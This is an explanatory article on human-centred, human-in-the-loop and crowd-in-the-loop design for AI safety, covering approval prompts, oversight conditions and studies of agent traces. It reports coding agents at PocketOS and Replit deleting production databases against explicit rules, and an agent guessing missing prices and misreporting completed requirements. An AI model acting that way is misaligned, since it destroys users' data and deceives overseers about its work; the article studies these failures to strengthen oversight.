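# Human-centred, human-in-the-loop and crowd-in-the-loop design for safe AI systems

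## What are human-centred design, human-in-the-loop and crowd-in-the-loop?

Human-centred design, human-in-the-loop and crowd-in-the-loop are three ways of involving people to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system safer. In human-centred design, developers build a system around the needs, abilities and limits of the people who use it or are affected by it, and test it with them. With human-in-the-loop, a person must supply, approve or correct something before the system's action takes effect. With crowd-in-the-loop, many people train, test, steer or veto the system through their combined judgements. One product can use all three.

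### The loop and the people around it

The word "loop" comes from control engineering. A controller senses the state of something, decides what to do, acts, and checks the result, which feeds into the next round. A thermostat does this with the temperature of a room. An AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, does it with files and commands. *Loop engineering*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a similar cycle in which a coding agent gathers context, takes action, checks its work and repeats if necessary.

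In April 2026 a loop of this kind failed at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs rental businesses. According to the founder, Jer Crane, in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor deleted the company's production (live) database of customer data and the backups with a single call to its cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds, and the outage lasted 30 hours according to the OECD's incident entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026) reported that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless explicitly asked. Nine months earlier, an agent from the software company Replit had reportedly wiped a live database during a declared freeze on changes, losing records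 on more than 1,200 executives according to Fortune (2025). Both agents were under a rule that forbade the action, but apparently nobody had to approve the command before it ran.

Human-centred design involves people long before a coding agent is about to delete a database. Designers who have watched engineers use the tool might give the agent a password that doesn't allow it to delete live data, or write a warning that shows the database's name and how many customers are in it. With a person *in* the loop, the agent proposes the command and waits for permission to run it. With a person *on* the loop, someone watches the agent work, and the command runs unless they interrupt it. At PocketOS, that person would have had nine seconds to interrupt it. With everybody *out* of the loop, the agent runs the command and people learn of it afterwards.

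A crowd can contribute at several points. Hundreds of engineers might label sample commands as safe or dangerous during the model's training, or five reviewers might vote on whether the deletion should go ahead.

### What "human-centred" adds to "usable"

Human-centred design is the only one of the three approaches with an official definition. *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), an international standard that ISO confirmed in 2025, defines it as an approach that aims to make interactive systems more usable by focusing on how people use them and applying knowledge from ergonomics. The standard uses "human-centred" instead of the older "user-centred" because a system also affects people who never use it directly. At PocketOS, those people would include anyone whose booking was lost with the database.

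The standard lists reduced risk of harm among the benefits of usable systems, but it does not cover health and safety in detail, so a team can follow it closely and still ship an agent with far too much access. When human-centred design is used as a safety method, it has to account for people's limits (how long they can pay attention, how fast they can react) as well as their convenience.

Human-centred design is older than AI. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, traces it to the Second World War, after which designers began to adapt machines to operators instead of relying on selection and training to fit operators to machines. The same problem returned with the personal computers of the 1980s because their makers had designed mainly for experts. Xu thinks AI raises it again, and he asks developers to build systems both "for" and "with" people.

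### Three origins of "human-in-the-loop"

The phrase "human-in-the-loop" was first used in aviation and industry. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) divides the field's history from 1940 to 1985 into three fifteen-year phases. Researchers first studied displays and controls, then modelled the whole closed loop, including the human operator, and finally turned to computers that could help with the operator's decisions or carry them out.

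By that last phase, many operators had moved from steering to supervising, which Sheridan called supervisory control. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) quotes his definition, in which operators are "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer" that closes the control loop by itself. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) compares this arrangement to a manager giving staff general directions and getting summaries back. The supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary, and learns something for the next plan. Supervisors alternate quickly between monitoring and making small adjustments, but use what they learn to change their plans only over long intervals.

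A simple example is a lift operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses a button to reopen the closing doors. In current terms, the operator is *on* the loop, because the doors close unless someone acts. Older engineering papers about humans "in the loop" often describe people in this position, who have much less control than the modern definition implies.

The clearest definitions of these positions come from debates about weapons. In Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an in-the-loop weapon selects targets and uses force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon does both itself, but an operator can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input. Human Rights Watch also counted an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if its supervisor could do too little to matter. One system that worried it was the C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots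 down incoming rockets and mortar shells. The military analyst Peter Singer, whom Human Rights Watch quotes, estimated that an operator had half a second to override it and thought few would overrule the machine anyway. The SGR-1, a South Korean sentry robot, needed a human command to fire, but switching it to its automatic mode could take the person out of the loop.

Automation runs along a continuum from fully manual to fully automatic, as Wickens, Hollands and colleagues (2015) explain in *Engineering Psychology and Human Performance*. "In", "on" and "out" of the loop are convenient names for regions of this continuum, but engineers have long used finer distinctions. A scale from 1978 already marked ten levels.

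The third origin is machine learning, where the phrase means something else. *A Survey of Human-in-the-Loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes the aim as producing an accurate model at minimum cost by adding human knowledge to the training process. People clean data, label examples (for instance, by marking an email as spam) and correct the model's mistakes. In one study that the survey covers, human help raised the share of outliers that a system found in its data from 88% to 94%. A common technique is active learning, in which the learning program selects the examples whose labels would help it most and sends only those to a person.

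The person has no authority in these systems. Natarajan and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, point out that the AI controls the decision process while human input guides it towards a better answer, and that researchers usually judge the result by the system's accuracy. A labeller improves the model's later behaviour but cannot stop what it is doing now.

### One phrase for four stages

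Because of this mixed history, people now use "human-in-the-loop" for human involvement at almost any point in a system's life. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) defines it as a set of oversight mechanisms that can apply to data collection, model design, training, evaluation or use. Oversight at these stages contributes to safety in very different ways, as the database example shows.

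| Stage | What people do | Can they prevent the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Decide what the agent can reach and what a warning shows | Yes, if they withhold the permission |
| Training | Label sample commands as safe or dangerous | They can only make such a command less likely |
| Testing | Try to provoke a destructive command before release | Only if the developer acts on what they find |
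| Operation | Approve, refuse or interrupt the command | Yes, if they notice the danger in time |

A vendor that advertises a "human in the loop" may mean any row of this table. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to this vagueness in *Humanwashing*, whose title likens it to greenwashing. They distinguish two meanings of "loop". Keeping a colleague "in the loop" means keeping her informed, without expecting her to act. In a control loop, somebody or something has to send instructions back to the machine. A company can therefore give an employee information and describe her as though she had control. They advise asking first whether the person takes part in training or in live decisions, and then what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it.

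Wilson and colleagues go further and argue that deployed decision systems contain no loop, because the outcome does not routinely flow back to the source of the information. That seems right for a program that scores a loan application once. But a coding agent does work in a loop, since it reads the result of each command before choosing the next, so it makes sense to ask where in that loop a person is involved.

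From here on, "human-in-the-loop" means only that a person must supply, approve or correct something before an action takes effect. When people are involved in training, testing or design, those terms are used instead.

### From one person to a crowd

"Crowd-in-the-loop" has no settled definition. The idea grew out of crowdsourcing, in which an organisation spreads a task over many people, usually online, and human computation, in which a program gives people the steps it cannot perform and combines their answers. Related terms are also loosely defined. In a 2020 workshop paper, *What Can Crowd Computing Do for the Next Generation of AI Systems?*, Gadiraju and Yang note that researchers have tied "crowd computing" to crowdsourcing, human computation, social computing and even cloud computing.

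Most work in this tradition has used crowds to produce training data, which Gadiraju and Yang find too narrow. The survey *Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning* (2022) found that most studies paired one worker with one system, and it called for research on crowds that cooperate on harder tasks, such as evaluating and interpreting models. *Making Better Use of the Crowd* covers earlier projects in which crowds judged the quality of models or helped find the faulty component in a computer vision system.

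Here the term covers all of these uses, as well as live supervision. A crowd differs from a group of individual reviewers because its members' judgements are combined. If twenty people each check a different command, the company has twenty humans in the loop, but it has a crowd if five people check the same command and a rule turns their answers into one decision. The choice of rule can change the outcome. If two of the five object to deleting the database, the deletion goes ahead under a majority vote but is blocked if any member can veto it.

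### Four jobs

These designs may include people to detect errors, supply knowledge, set values or be accountable. Rahwan's example of error detection is a credit-scoring system that rejects an adult because somebody mistyped the applicant's age, a mistake that a clerk might notice from the photograph. He describes accountability as having someone who will bear the consequences of a failure and so has a reason to prevent it. This person can be a drone operator in a tight control loop or a programmer who spends years working on a self-driving car.

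Labellers and experts supply knowledge that the system lacks. Setting values is different because there may be no error to find. Engineers, for example, have no special authority to decide how much risk a driverless car may shift from its passengers to pedestrians. Rahwan therefore proposes putting "society in the loop" for systems with broad effects.

A person or group may do one of these jobs but not another. An engineer who clicks "allow" on a deletion may have to answer for it even if the screen showed too little for her to recognise the danger. An anonymous crowd might spot the danger easily but leave nobody to answer for a mistake.

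### Catch rate and false alarm rate

Error detection is the easiest of the four jobs to measure. Measuring it requires both the catch rate, which is the share of harmful outputs that a reviewer stops, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless outputs that the reviewer stops.

Suppose a coding agent proposes 1,000 commands in a week, 10 of them harmful. A reviewer stops 8 of the harmful commands and 99 of the 990 harmless ones, so her catch rate is 80% and her false alarm rate is 10%. About twelve of every thirteen commands she stops are harmless, and two harmful ones still get through. Both rates are needed to judge a reviewer, because she could catch every harmful command by refusing everything or avoid all false alarms by approving everything.

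Companies can collect approval figures without knowing which commands were dangerous, so these figures don't measure the catch rate or the false alarm rate. Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A reviewer who approved the same share in the imaginary week would stop 30 commands. If those included all 10 harmful ones, the catch rate would be 100% and the false alarm rate about 2%. If all 30 were harmless, the catch rate would be zero and the false alarm rate about 3%. To tell these cases apart, somebody has to know in advance which commands are harmful, so experimenters plant dangerous commands among the ordinary ones. In one such test, which the programmer Simon Willison summarised, 13.6% of 1,053 paid participants refused the planted command.

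## What can design do for safety before anyone supervises the system?

Most participants in that test let the planted command through. Designers can reduce the harm from such a lapse because they decide what an agent can reach, which of its actions people can reverse, what a reviewer sees, and how often the agent must ask for permission. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a company can require even a very capable model to stop for permission.

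### The design cycle, applied to an agent that edits files

Under the ISO standard for human-centred design, a team studies the context of use, specifies requirements, produces designs and evaluates them, then repeats these four activities using what it has learned. Repetition is needed because nobody can specify every detail of an interaction at the start. A company might follow this cycle to build an agent that tidies and edits the files on an office's shared drive.

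The context of use covers the users, their goals and tasks, their resources, and their technical, social and organisational environment. The designers would visit the office, write profiles of the staff and describe how they handle files now. They might learn that two departments keep different files under the same name, that a folder labelled "old" holds the tax records, or that staff plan to start the agent and go to a meeting. An accuracy test of the model would reveal none of this. The last hazard is realistic. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, an interface to an agent that operates a web browser and handles files. Eight of them wanted to leave it running while they did something else, so a safety measure that relies on the user watching live would fail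 for them.

Next, the team turns its observations into requirements it can test, such as "A user can restore any file the agent changed in the past 30 days within two minutes" rather than "Users can trust the agent." Writing requirements down also exposes conflicts. For example, the office manager may want no interruptions while the accountant wants to approve every deletion. If the team doesn't resolve this in the requirements, a programmer will decide it by choosing a default.

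The third activity produces designs, from rough sketches to working prototypes. Even a sketch can reveal a hazard. For example, if the confirmation window has room for only 20 characters, "Client contracts 2025 – signed" and "Client contracts 2025 – drafts" look the same. A prototype might show that the agent deletes the original file before checking that the copy has saved.

In the evaluation, people who resemble the eventual users try the agent on realistic tasks. To learn about safety, the team has to plant mistakes, such as a proposal to delete the wrong folder, and count how many people notice. ISO's list of outputs also includes long-term monitoring, which can reveal problems that a one-hour session cannot, such as users who read every message in the first week but none by the third month. Experts can also inspect a design without any users, usually against a checklist of known faults.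 Desolda, Esposito and colleagues, in *Designing and Evaluating Human-Centred AI Systems*, found few established checklists for AI systems of this kind. They suggest starting from the general design guidelines published by Microsoft and Google researchers.

### How 22 safety projects used these methods

Real projects often skip the first step. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 demonstrator projects on the safety of AI, robots and autonomous vehicles, all supported by one research programme. Seven were in health and social care, four in the car industry and three at sea, and the rest ranged from aviation to fruit farming. The reviewers looked for human-centred methods and judged where such methods could have helped.

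Only one project used a method for studying the wider work system. Its researchers were preparing to bring an AI platform, already piloted in Copenhagen, into the Welsh Ambulance Service. They observed and interviewed people there and grouped their findings under six headings: people, tasks, tools, organisation, physical environment and external environment. They also mapped everyone with a part in the service. Their recommendations therefore covered the ambulance service as well as the software.

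Consulting stakeholders was much more common. One team surveyed medical staff, carers and potential users about a robot for assisted living, and another convened a panel on autonomous ships. This helps, but people can only report hazards they have noticed or can imagine. A project on fruit-picking robots listed hazards and scored their severity, but the reviewers could not tell whether the team had considered the whole farm, and thought the list might be incomplete. A few projects in quarrying, manufacturing and driving used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for accidents caused by interactions between parts as well as by broken parts.

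Preston and colleagues also found that project teams used "human-centred" loosely, often for any technology that directly affects people. One team used it for a neural network that predicts how a driver will respond when asked to take back control of a car. The team involved users in the evaluation, but the reviewers saw little sign that it had considered anything beyond the driver and the software.

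The review is good evidence that studying the context of use is rare, since the projects it covered were devoted to safety. It is weaker evidence that the omission did harm, because the reviewers did not compare accident rates and were arguing for a new human-centred assurance framework when they identified the gap.

### Can automation and human control both be high?

In 1978, Sheridan and William Verplank devised a ten-level scale of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the human. Human-in-the-loop corresponds to level 5 and human-on-the-loop to level 6, where the person has a limited time to veto the computer's action. On this scale, designers can add automation only by taking control away from people.

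Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, calls the one-dimensional scale "mind-limiting" and replaces it with a chart with separate axes for automation and human control. His everyday example of a design high on both is the phone camera. The software adjusts focus and exposure and compensates for shaking hands, while the user frames the picture, previews it, and can tap the screen if the camera has focused on the wrong thing.

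Pumps for pain relief after surgery provide an example for each corner of the chart. A drip that delivers a fixed dose of morphine has little automation and gives the patient little control. A pump that sets the dose from body sensors is more automated, but the sensors don't measure how much pain the patient feels. A third design lets the patient trigger doses, with a lockout of six to ten minutes between them and a cap on the total dose to prevent an overdose. Shneiderman's preferred pump keeps the trigger and the limits and adds sensors and machine learning to choose a suitable dose. It also explains the limits to the patient, and a hospital control centre monitors hundreds of pumps at once.

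He does not want every product in that corner. An airbag or a pacemaker has to act before anyone could decide, so its safety depends on design, testing and monitoring many units in use. Too much automatic control can also be dangerous. Boeing's MCAS, an automatic flight-control system on the 737 MAX, relied on a single sensor. The manual did not mention it, and pilots were not trained to override it. Too much human control is also dangerous, so pilots cannot engage a jet's reverse thrusters until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

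Shneiderman argues from examples, and he admits that researchers still need objective measures of control and automation. Without them, nobody can place a new product on the chart or test whether products in the corner he favours have fewer accidents.

Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, think either a person or a machine should control a given task, and that "anything in between only causes problems for system performance". When a machine is almost perfect, the person kept as its backup comes to rely on it and is not ready to take over. Their "cliff-edge" principle is to hold automation back until it can do the whole task with perfect reliability, and then hand the task over in one step. Until then, engineers should use the same technology to inform people. For example, the sensors in adaptive cruise control could warn drivers that they are closing on the car ahead,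 and the drivers would do the braking themselves.

Young and Stanton acknowledge that waiting could do harm, since some models suggest that automated cars only slightly safer than human drivers would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. They reply that such models may leave out accidents caused by poor handovers. Applied strictly, their standard of perfect reliability would also rule out almost every AI agent that edits files.

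The two positions are closer than they sound. Young and Stanton accept automation that gives each subtask one controller, as in the phone camera, where the software controls the exposure and the person chooses the picture. They object when a person must stand by to take over a task if the machine fails at it. Whether that arrangement can work depends partly on how much time there is to respond. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) cites a study suggesting that automation may be better at handling a failure in time-critical situations, while a person should take over in most others.

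File editing is rarely urgent, so designers can have the agent edit a copy and let a person decide whether it replaces the original. That person doesn't have to prevent a disaster within nine seconds. The objection still partly applies, though, because they have to stay alert while judging edits that are nearly always fine.

### Measures for particular errors

Undo deals with mistakes that people notice only after the agent has acted. Staging, in which the agent works on a copy or queues its actions, gives them a chance to catch mistakes beforehand. According to *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), whether people can reverse an action depends on the tool and how practical it is to roll back, not on who authorised the action. An approved deletion is as permanent as an unapproved one. As PocketOS found, a backup is only a safeguard if the agent cannot reach it. Some actions cannot be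 undone. Nobody can recall an email that a customer has read, but a ten-minute delay before sending would leave time to stop it.

Limited permissions protect against any error that ends in a forbidden action, whether the agent misunderstood the user or followed malicious instructions hidden in a web page. They matter more as agents take over other decisions. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes five levels of agent. At the fourth, people decide which functions exist, and the system decides which of them to use, when and how. The list of functions is then the main control people have left. At the fifth, the system writes and runs new code, and the paper argues against building agents that can do this beyond predefined constraints. Its review of products and literature supports the general claim that risk grows as users give up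 control, but doesn't show where the limit should be. Coding agents already routinely write and run new code, so their safety depends heavily on the constraints placed on them.

Somebody has to write those constraints, and the people who know the dangers may not be programmers. *Let's Keep It Safe* (2019) tested ways for online workers to write them for an AI system in education. In the first design, workers judged whether a single action was safe in a single situation. This was easy to understand but impractical for a system with many situations. The researchers then built an interface that let workers write general rules without programming, which made them much more efficient and improved data quality. In our imaginary office, the accountant could use a similar interface to write "never delete anything in a folder that contains invoices". But rules cover only the dangers somebody thought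 of.

Designers can have an agent show users its plan before acting, to catch misunderstandings of the goal. Magentic-UI lets users edit the plan before the agent starts, so someone buying museum tickets can tell it to use the museum's own website instead of a reseller's. But a plan can't include decisions that nobody foresaw. When the agent was comparing aquarium ticket prices and could not find the youth price, it often estimated it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite a study by He and colleagues in which involving users in planning did not help them trust the agent appropriately.

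Displaying uncertainty is meant for that kind of guess. The file agent could mark a contract as "possibly out of date" or list the assumptions behind an edit. The display is most useful if it separates information the agent could not find from information that contradicts the request, because users would respond to the two differently. Its main weakness is that an agent that does not detect its mistake will display no uncertainty about it.

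Designers can add deliberate friction to discourage hasty approval. An interface might make the user type a folder's name before deleting it, or keep the "approve" button inactive for a few seconds. The best-known evidence concerns cognitive forcing, which means making people think for themselves before they accept a machine's suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three versions with 199 participants. One version showed the AI's suggestion only after the participant had made a first decision, another made the participant wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with interfaces that only presented a suggestion and an explanation. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, and people who enjoy effortful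 thinking benefited more than others.

The decision aid in that experiment offered one suggestion at a time. An agent may take dozens of steps before anyone looks, and it is unclear where in the sequence a forced pause would help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues list cognitive forcing for agents as future work. Their experiments tested whether a better display would be enough.

### Finding errors in an agent's trace

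A trace is the record of an agent's work that its interface shows to the user, including the agent's plan, actions, stated reasons and screenshots. In the first of three studies, twelve employees tried Magentic-UI with its ordinary trace. Working with the agent, they got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe collections, and ten of twelve calculations of the savings from an aquarium pass. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent had estimated the youth price. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Participants found the trace long and repetitive. One read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart had only two.

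The second study, also with twelve participants, compared three shorter displays of a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A "citation" display gave a short written justification with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed what a correct answer required, whether the agent had met each requirement, and what it had assumed.

| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time per task |
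|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Participants did best with the specification but took longest. Each display came with different tasks, so easier questions may explain some of the gap. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart made the process easiest to follow, but its users caught the fewest errors. A sensible sequence of steps can still contain a misread price, and a summary of the steps leaves out the detail that would reveal it.

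For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace, with highlights and links between each requirement and its evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference of two judgements out of 48.

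The paper's breakdown of right and wrong verdicts implies that the catch rate did not change, with participants catching 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came from false alarms, which fell from two to none. Participants who missed an error were more confident with the new trace, averaging 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary one. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside each requirement raised this confidence. They had based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete also got a tick.

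The study had only twelve participants, all from one kind of workplace, so these figures are rough, and the range of statistical uncertainty around the time saving includes zero. Participants could also use a browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the interfaces. The tasks were factual questions, so the study can't show how people would react to a dangerous command. Still, it is a warning to any team that evaluates an oversight screen by asking users how confident they feel, because the new interface succeeded on that measure.

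### Convenience, caution and the people nobody asked

A team can follow the design cycle faithfully and still remove its own safeguards. ISO defines usability as effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a particular context. A forced pause before a deletion makes work less efficient, and if Buçinca's participants are typical, users will dislike it. The team may therefore remove the pause after a few rounds of feedback. Similarly, participants in the second trace study on average liked the full, detailed trace least but ranked it best for checking the agent's work.

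One remedy is to make safety a separate requirement, such as a minimum catch rate for planted errors, and to reject any redesign that misses it, however popular. More friction is not always safer, because people look for ways around safeguards that annoy them. Shneiderman mentions cars that lock their doors so often that drivers find it annoying. Magentic-UI uses friction selectively by requiring approval for irreversible actions. This seems a sensible default for the file agent too, which could rename a document freely but would need approval before emptying a folder with no backup.

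Feedback also depends on whom the team invites. The ISO standard covers everyone a system affects, but its principle of continuous involvement is about users. Engineers who test a coding agent can complain about slow approvals, but the team is unlikely to invite a rental company's customers. In one healthcare project that Preston and colleagues reviewed, the team consulted manufacturers to develop guidance for developers and regulators. The manufacturers could explain what was practical to build, but patients might have raised different dangers.

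Some organisations use an ethical impact assessment to look for such effects before, during and after a system's release. Desolda and colleagues warn that these assessments require expertise in ethics, law and technology that small organisations often lack. An audit of the algorithm for bias is easier to arrange but covers less. For the file agent, a simpler first step would be to list whose information is on the drive and interview a few of those people, including clients and former staff. They may disagree with the office, and with one another, about how much risk is acceptable, and interface testing cannot settle that disagreement.

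## How does a person in the loop prevent harm?

A person in the loop prevents harm by changing what a system does next, so how much harm she can prevent depends first on which changes the design allows. Some systems only let her stop an action. Others have her choose between options or give input repeatedly as they work. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) sorts these arrangements into three formal types, using a tool from the theory of computation.

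### Stopping, choosing and steering

The tool is the oracle machine, an imaginary computer that pauses at certain points, asks an outside source (the oracle) a question and continues with the answer. Here the oracle is a person. The developer writes the program without knowing what the person's answers will be, and the theory doesn't require them to be correct or even consistent.

The types differ in how many *real queries* the program makes. A question is a real query if different answers leave different sets of results possible. It isn't one if the program ignores the answer, or if every answer leads to the same result by a different path. The person can also reply to any question with an emergency stop, but that option alone does not make the question a real query.

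*Trivial monitoring* involves no real queries. In an example from Chiodo and colleagues, a driver gives a route planner her start and destination, and she takes or ignores the one route it shows. An *endpoint action* involves exactly one real query, at the end. The planner offers several routes, perhaps the fastest and the most fuel-efficient, and the driver picks one. An *involved interaction* has more than one real query, with no limit fixed in advance. The driver might begin with "I want to visit my sibling". The planner asks when she is travelling, then what she needs to bring, and so on, using each answer to choose the next question. It may end up suggesting that she take the train, or travel on a day closer to her sibling's birthday.

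By this test, an agent that proposes a command and waits for "allow" or "refuse" is under trivial monitoring, even though the command can't run without the person's approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two options in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. "User confirmation" asks for simple approval, while the stronger option, "return of control", lets the operator change the action's parameters or add context before it runs.

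A person whose influence on the computation is "trivial" can still be important. One refusal would have saved the PocketOS database, and Chiodo and colleagues agree that stopping a system is a crucial safety role.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a person's answers affect what a company's system does. Anyone can show that a person is present, but the company could ask her a dozen questions and discard the replies, so somebody has to analyse the program to show that her answers matter.

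### Do more real questions make a system safer?

Chiodo and colleagues argue that the arrangements that rely most on human input have the greatest potential for safety. Part of their argument is the mathematical result that a program able to question an oracle repeatedly can solve more problems than one that gets a single answer from the same oracle at the end. They add that each question has to describe the work in terms a person understands. Repeated questions therefore break one large black box into several smaller ones and give the person more chances to correct a mistake, but they also make it harder to tell whose decision caused a failure.

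The mathematics concerns what a program could do with the right answers, which people do not always give. In an example from the same paper, twenty yes-or-no questions about a route carry as much information as one choice from a list of 2²⁰ (over a million) routes. The two are almost equivalent in theory, but a driver can manage the twenty questions and would never get through the list. Human limits make repeated questions useful here, but Chiodo and colleagues accept that long interaction can also tire people, let biases build up, and make shallow engagement look like real involvement.

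Experiments only partly support the claim. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) describes an experiment in which 248 people used an assistant for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. The assistant wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some approved or corrected each action, some did both, and some did neither. Results were correct 54% of the time with no involvement, 53% with involvement only in execution, 47% with involvement only in planning, and 56% with involvement in both. Involvement also made the work more mentally demanding.

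Human involvement improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others, which the averages don't show. In a currency exchange task, the assistant's plan combined two transactions into one step, and the result was always wrong unless someone edited the plan. Even with edits, only 10% to 13% of results were correct. In planning a trip to Japan, the assistant often chose an itinerary that did not match the request, and people who checked its actions raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23%. But the plan for setting an alarm was already perfect, and when people edited it and left the execution to the assistant, correct results fell from 95% to 75%. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. With a better agent, people would have fewer errors to fix and more chances to make a good plan worse.

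Timing seems to matter as much as the number of questions. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 participants monitored agents and fixed the agents' mistakes, either at the end of a task or at intermediate points chosen by a mathematical model. The intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. An early error can spoil every later step, so someone who checks only at the end has to find it and redo the rest. Checking every step would also waste time, and in earlier interviews one participant said of doing so, "I'd rather do it myself." The experiment measured time, so it is only indirect evidence about safety.

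A person can sometimes prevent harm simply by stopping an AI agent. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites that used dark patterns, design tricks that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants fell for the tricks less often when they supervised the agent. They often avoided the tricks by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the full terms and conditions, though this left the task unfinished. Participants also wanted more say at other points. For example, one agent asked for confirmation before placing an order but chose between several valid options without consulting them.

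The number of real questions the machine asks is therefore a poor measure of safety by itself. A question helps most when the machine has made a mistake or lacks a fact, the person can recognise this, and later steps depend on the answer. A well-timed yes-or-no question may protect just as well against a single irreversible action.

### What the person needs

A person with a working "refuse" button can still fail to prevent harm. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and derives four conditions that an effective overseer must meet.

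The person in the loop needs *causal power*, meaning that she can change the system or its effects. Someone who works beside a factory robot may need a stop button, but staff who use a program that recommends university applicants may only need to be able to disregard its advice. A stop button that doesn't work is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

The person in the loop also needs *epistemic access*, which means understanding enough to recognise the risk and know what would reduce it. Approval screens often don't provide this understanding. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traced 31 of the 290 user reports it analysed to uninformative approval prompts. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves any code hidden in that file.

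*Self-control* means that the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. It depends on the job as well as her character. If watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the overseer lacks self-control in this sense. A person who hits a stop button by reflex still has it.

Finally, she needs *fitting intentions*, meaning she has to want to reduce the risk. Malice can obviously prevent this, and a conflict of roles can have a similar effect. A hiring manager who must invite only the best candidates may be reluctant to correct an unfair ranking if that means inviting people who look weaker on paper. Accountability rules can also discourage intervention. If a company requires a written report for every override, an employee who is unsure how to justify one may let the error through.

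Sterz and colleagues reached these conditions by argument, and they deliberately leave open how much of each is sufficient, since a factory and an admissions office need different amounts. The conditions are still a useful checklist because strength in one cannot make up for the absence of another. For example, a supervisor at PocketOS would have had nine seconds to act, so expert knowledge would not have helped.

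The conditions can also affect one another. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than people who had a meaningful choice. The experiment measured how knowledgeable people felt, not what they knew, but the results suggest that an overseer with no real options may stop trying to understand the situation. Moving her from trivial monitoring to an involved interaction gives her more power, and often more understanding, but it also uses up attention that she needs for self-control.

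### Oversight beyond the single case

A radiologist who meets all four conditions can still judge only the scan in front of her. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides oversight into at least three layers. Its example is an AI tool that looks for bleeding on head scans, highlights suspicious regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage.

In the *real-time* layer, the radiologist compares the tool's output with the image, the patient's history and earlier scans. If she thinks the tool is wrong, she can override it, correct the report or ask for a second opinion. In the *systemic* layer, senior radiologists and safety staff review many cases together, perhaps weekly or monthly. They look for rising false alarms, worsening accuracy or errors concentrated in one group of patients. If they find a problem, they can have the tool retrained or restrict its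 use. In the *compliance* layer, compliance officers and regulators check the tool against the law, its certification and the hospital's contracts. They can order changes or withdraw approval.

Some faults are very hard to notice as they happen. Suppose the tool misses one bleed in 20 on images from a new scanner, and each radiologist sees two such bleeds a month. On average, a radiologist would work for ten months before seeing a miss, and she would have no reason to blame the scanner. A safety officer who pools the results of 20 radiologists would see about two misses a month, but only if the radiologists record their corrections. A radiologist who overrides the tool without reporting it protects that patient, but the hospital doesn't learn about the error.

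Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and head scans. In the hiring case, writing down who was responsible for what revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The framework can therefore expose gaps on paper, but Gaube and colleagues did not measure whether it reduces harm.

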